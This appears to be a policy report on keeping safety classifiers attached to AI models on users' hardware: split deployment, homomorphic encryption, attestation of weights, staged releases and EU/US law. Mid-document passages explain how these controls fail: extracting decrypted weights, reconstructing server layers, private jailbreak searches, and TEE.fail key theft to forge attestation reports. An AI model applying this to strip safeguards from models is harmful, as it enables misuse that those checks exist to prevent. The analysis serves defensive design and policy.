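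OpenRouter is a service that passes requests on to many hosts. Open models accounted for nearly a third of its tokens in late 2025, according to a Mozilla report summarised in *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* (Shrivastava, 2026). By June 2026, the five models with the most tokens were all open. Closed models still received more requests, but people use open models heavily for long coding jobs, which take many tokens per request.

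These figures don't measure how much people run models at home or on company servers. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* points out that OpenRouter's data misses this local use entirely, and that models with fewer than 15 billion weights are designed for ordinary hardware. Hosts probably handle most use of the very large models, but nobody knows how use of small models is divided between hosts and local hardware.

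Businesses also stay with hosts because running a model themselves takes skill. In Mozilla's survey, AI projects reached regular use 67% of the time with help from an established vendor and 33% of the time when a company built everything itself. The need for skill is a weaker obstacle to misuse, because an attacker needs only a model that works for a few days, not a reliable product.

### Closed models on users' devices

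Apple includes a small language model with recent iPhones and Macs. In 2025, it let other companies' apps use the model, which had about 3 billion weights, through Apple software that checks both prompts and answers. The apps send text to this software and never load the weights. Much like users of a hosted model, ordinary users of these apps can't remove the checks, even though the model and the checks run on their own devices.

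However, the owner of the device has the weights. A company can encrypt the file, but the device has to decrypt the weights to use them, so it must also hold or receive the key. DVD players likewise needed a key to show encrypted films, and in 1999 programmers released software that decrypted the discs on any computer. Someone who extracts a model's weights can also publish them for others to run without the checks.

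For now, the small size of these models limits the damage. A model that fits on a phone contains much less knowledge than Kimi K3, and an attacker can already download better models. The problem would become serious if a company put a highly capable closed model on its customers' machines.

Casper and colleagues discuss two ways to keep some control in that situation. In one, split deployment, the user's machine runs most of the network's layers and the developer's server runs the rest, so the model can't finish a token without the server. The server could run a probe on the activations it receives and stop replying if the probe's score is too high. But each token requires a round trip to the server, which at 50 milliseconds per trip would add 25 seconds to a 500-token answer. Attackers can also reconstruct the server's layers fairly easily when that part of the network is small.

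The alternative is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The user would hold an encrypted model, and only the developer could encrypt prompts for it, so every prompt would go through the developer first. Current software can handle models with tens of millions of weights, but Kimi K3 has at least 28,000 times as many.

### How attested hardware could tie a check to the weights

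Attestation offers a more practical approach. It lets a processor prove to a distant computer which program it is running. A developer could use this to supply encrypted weights that only work together with its safety classifier:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each processor and vouches for the matching public key, which others use to check the processor's signatures.
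2. The developer encrypts the weights with a key K and lets users download the encrypted file.
3. The user's machine loads the serving program and classifier into protected memory, which even the owner's operating system can't read. The processor calculates a hash of them, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character.
4. The program creates a temporary pair of keys in protected memory. The processor signs a report containing the hash, the temporary public key and a random number that the developer's server has just sent.
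5. The server checks that a genuine processor signed the report, that the hash belongs to an approved program, and that the random number is the right one. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old report.
6. The server encrypts K with the temporary public key and sends it back. Only the protected program can read K, decrypt the weights and start answering.

If the user deletes the line that calls the classifier, the hash changes and the server withholds K. When a model is spread over several graphics processors, each one has to pass the same kind of test, and the connections between them need encryption too.

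Attestation proves which program is running but doesn't show that it works correctly. The server would have approved the code that let 128 tokens through in Anthropic's test. Users could also look for jailbreaks in private. The developer could limit this by making K expire each day and renewing it only for programs that contain its latest classifier, or by having the approved program count flags and stop after too many.

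Attestation can enforce a safety check only if nobody gets an unencrypted copy of the weights, because an ordinary serving process can run such a copy without approval from the developer's server. Attestation therefore can't add a mandatory check to Kimi K3 or gpt-oss, whose weights are already public.

The risk of a leak also grows with the number of customers. If each customer has a 1% chance per year of leaking the weights, independently of the others, the yearly chance of at least one leak is 18% with 20 customers and over 99% with 500. The protection therefore suits a few carefully chosen customers much better than the general public.

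The 1% is an assumption, but the hardware can fail. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that requires physical access to the server and used equipment costing under $1,000. It recovered secret keys from protected programs on recent Intel and AMD server processors, including, in some cases, the key that signs the reports. A thief with that key can forge a report and receive K on an unprotected machine. Cloud companies can guard their buildings against this kind of attack, but a developer can't stop customers from opening their own servers.

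Attestation is already in use, mostly to protect customers from the companies that run the machines. Nvidia has supported it in data-centre processors since the H100. Apple uses it for Private Cloud Compute, its service for requests too large for a phone, so that the phone can check the server's software before sending personal data. A developer that supplied weights with a compulsory classifier would use the same technology to control the machine's owner, which is harder because the owner has physical access.

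Casper and colleagues call linking a model to secure hardware "hardware locking". They doubt it will be useful outside niche applications, partly because smaller developers may not be able to afford the equipment. They also point out that such a release isn't open-weight in the usual sense, because users can't run the model independently. They discuss hardware locking as a possible intermediate stage before full publication.

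### Releasing a model in stages

In most staged releases, the developer simply offers the model through its own service first, with its checks in place, and publishes the weights later. Moonshot waited two weeks before publishing Kimi K3's weights. Mistral opened a preview of its trillion-parameter Large 4 on October 6, 2026, and planned to publish the weights on October 27, after about three weeks of testing with developers, security experts and governments, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026).

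During the preview, the developer can see what people try to do with the model and can still withdraw it. But a preview with a classifier running shows only how the guarded model behaves, so the developer also needs to test the model without its classifiers and after hostile training. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing the effects of hostile training before release. They add that a developer could let customers fine-tune the model on any data during the preview, and so see realistic attempts at misuse while it can still act on them.

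Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that Mistral trained Large 4 for three more weeks during the preview, which raised its scores in coding and cyber defence. The improvement may help defenders, but it means the published model was more capable than the one outsiders first tested. It would be safer to freeze the model before the final tests, or repeat them on the finished version.

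Three weeks is enough to find obvious problems, but an attacker who knows the publication date can hold back an attack until then. A fixed date also pressures the developer to publish the model regardless of what the tests find. Staging protects more if the developer sets release conditions in advance and is willing to miss the date.

### Legal duties in the EU and the United States

The EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to meet certain duties since August 2025. Open models with a free licence are exempt from most of the documentation rules, but not if they pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Mistral trained Large 4 on 4,000 Nvidia processors for about two months. If each managed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the total would be

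4,000 × 10¹⁵ × 5.2 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁵

which is above the limit. Developers of such models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. The Act doesn't require them to make a classifier inseparable from the weights.

A voluntary code of practice gives developers more detailed advice. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that the code emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the people who will use the weights, because open models are hard to monitor after release. These duties fall on whoever places the model on the market. A host that serves someone else's weights unchanged has few duties under these rules, although it is the only party that could run a classifier on the traffic.

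Özcan and colleagues found that, as of July 2025, the United States had no enforceable federal framework specifically for open-weight models. The main guidance was the AI Risk Management Framework from the standards agency NIST, and following it is voluntary for developers and hosts. The government can still act under other laws, as it did when it used export controls against Fable 5, but such an order could not recall published weights.
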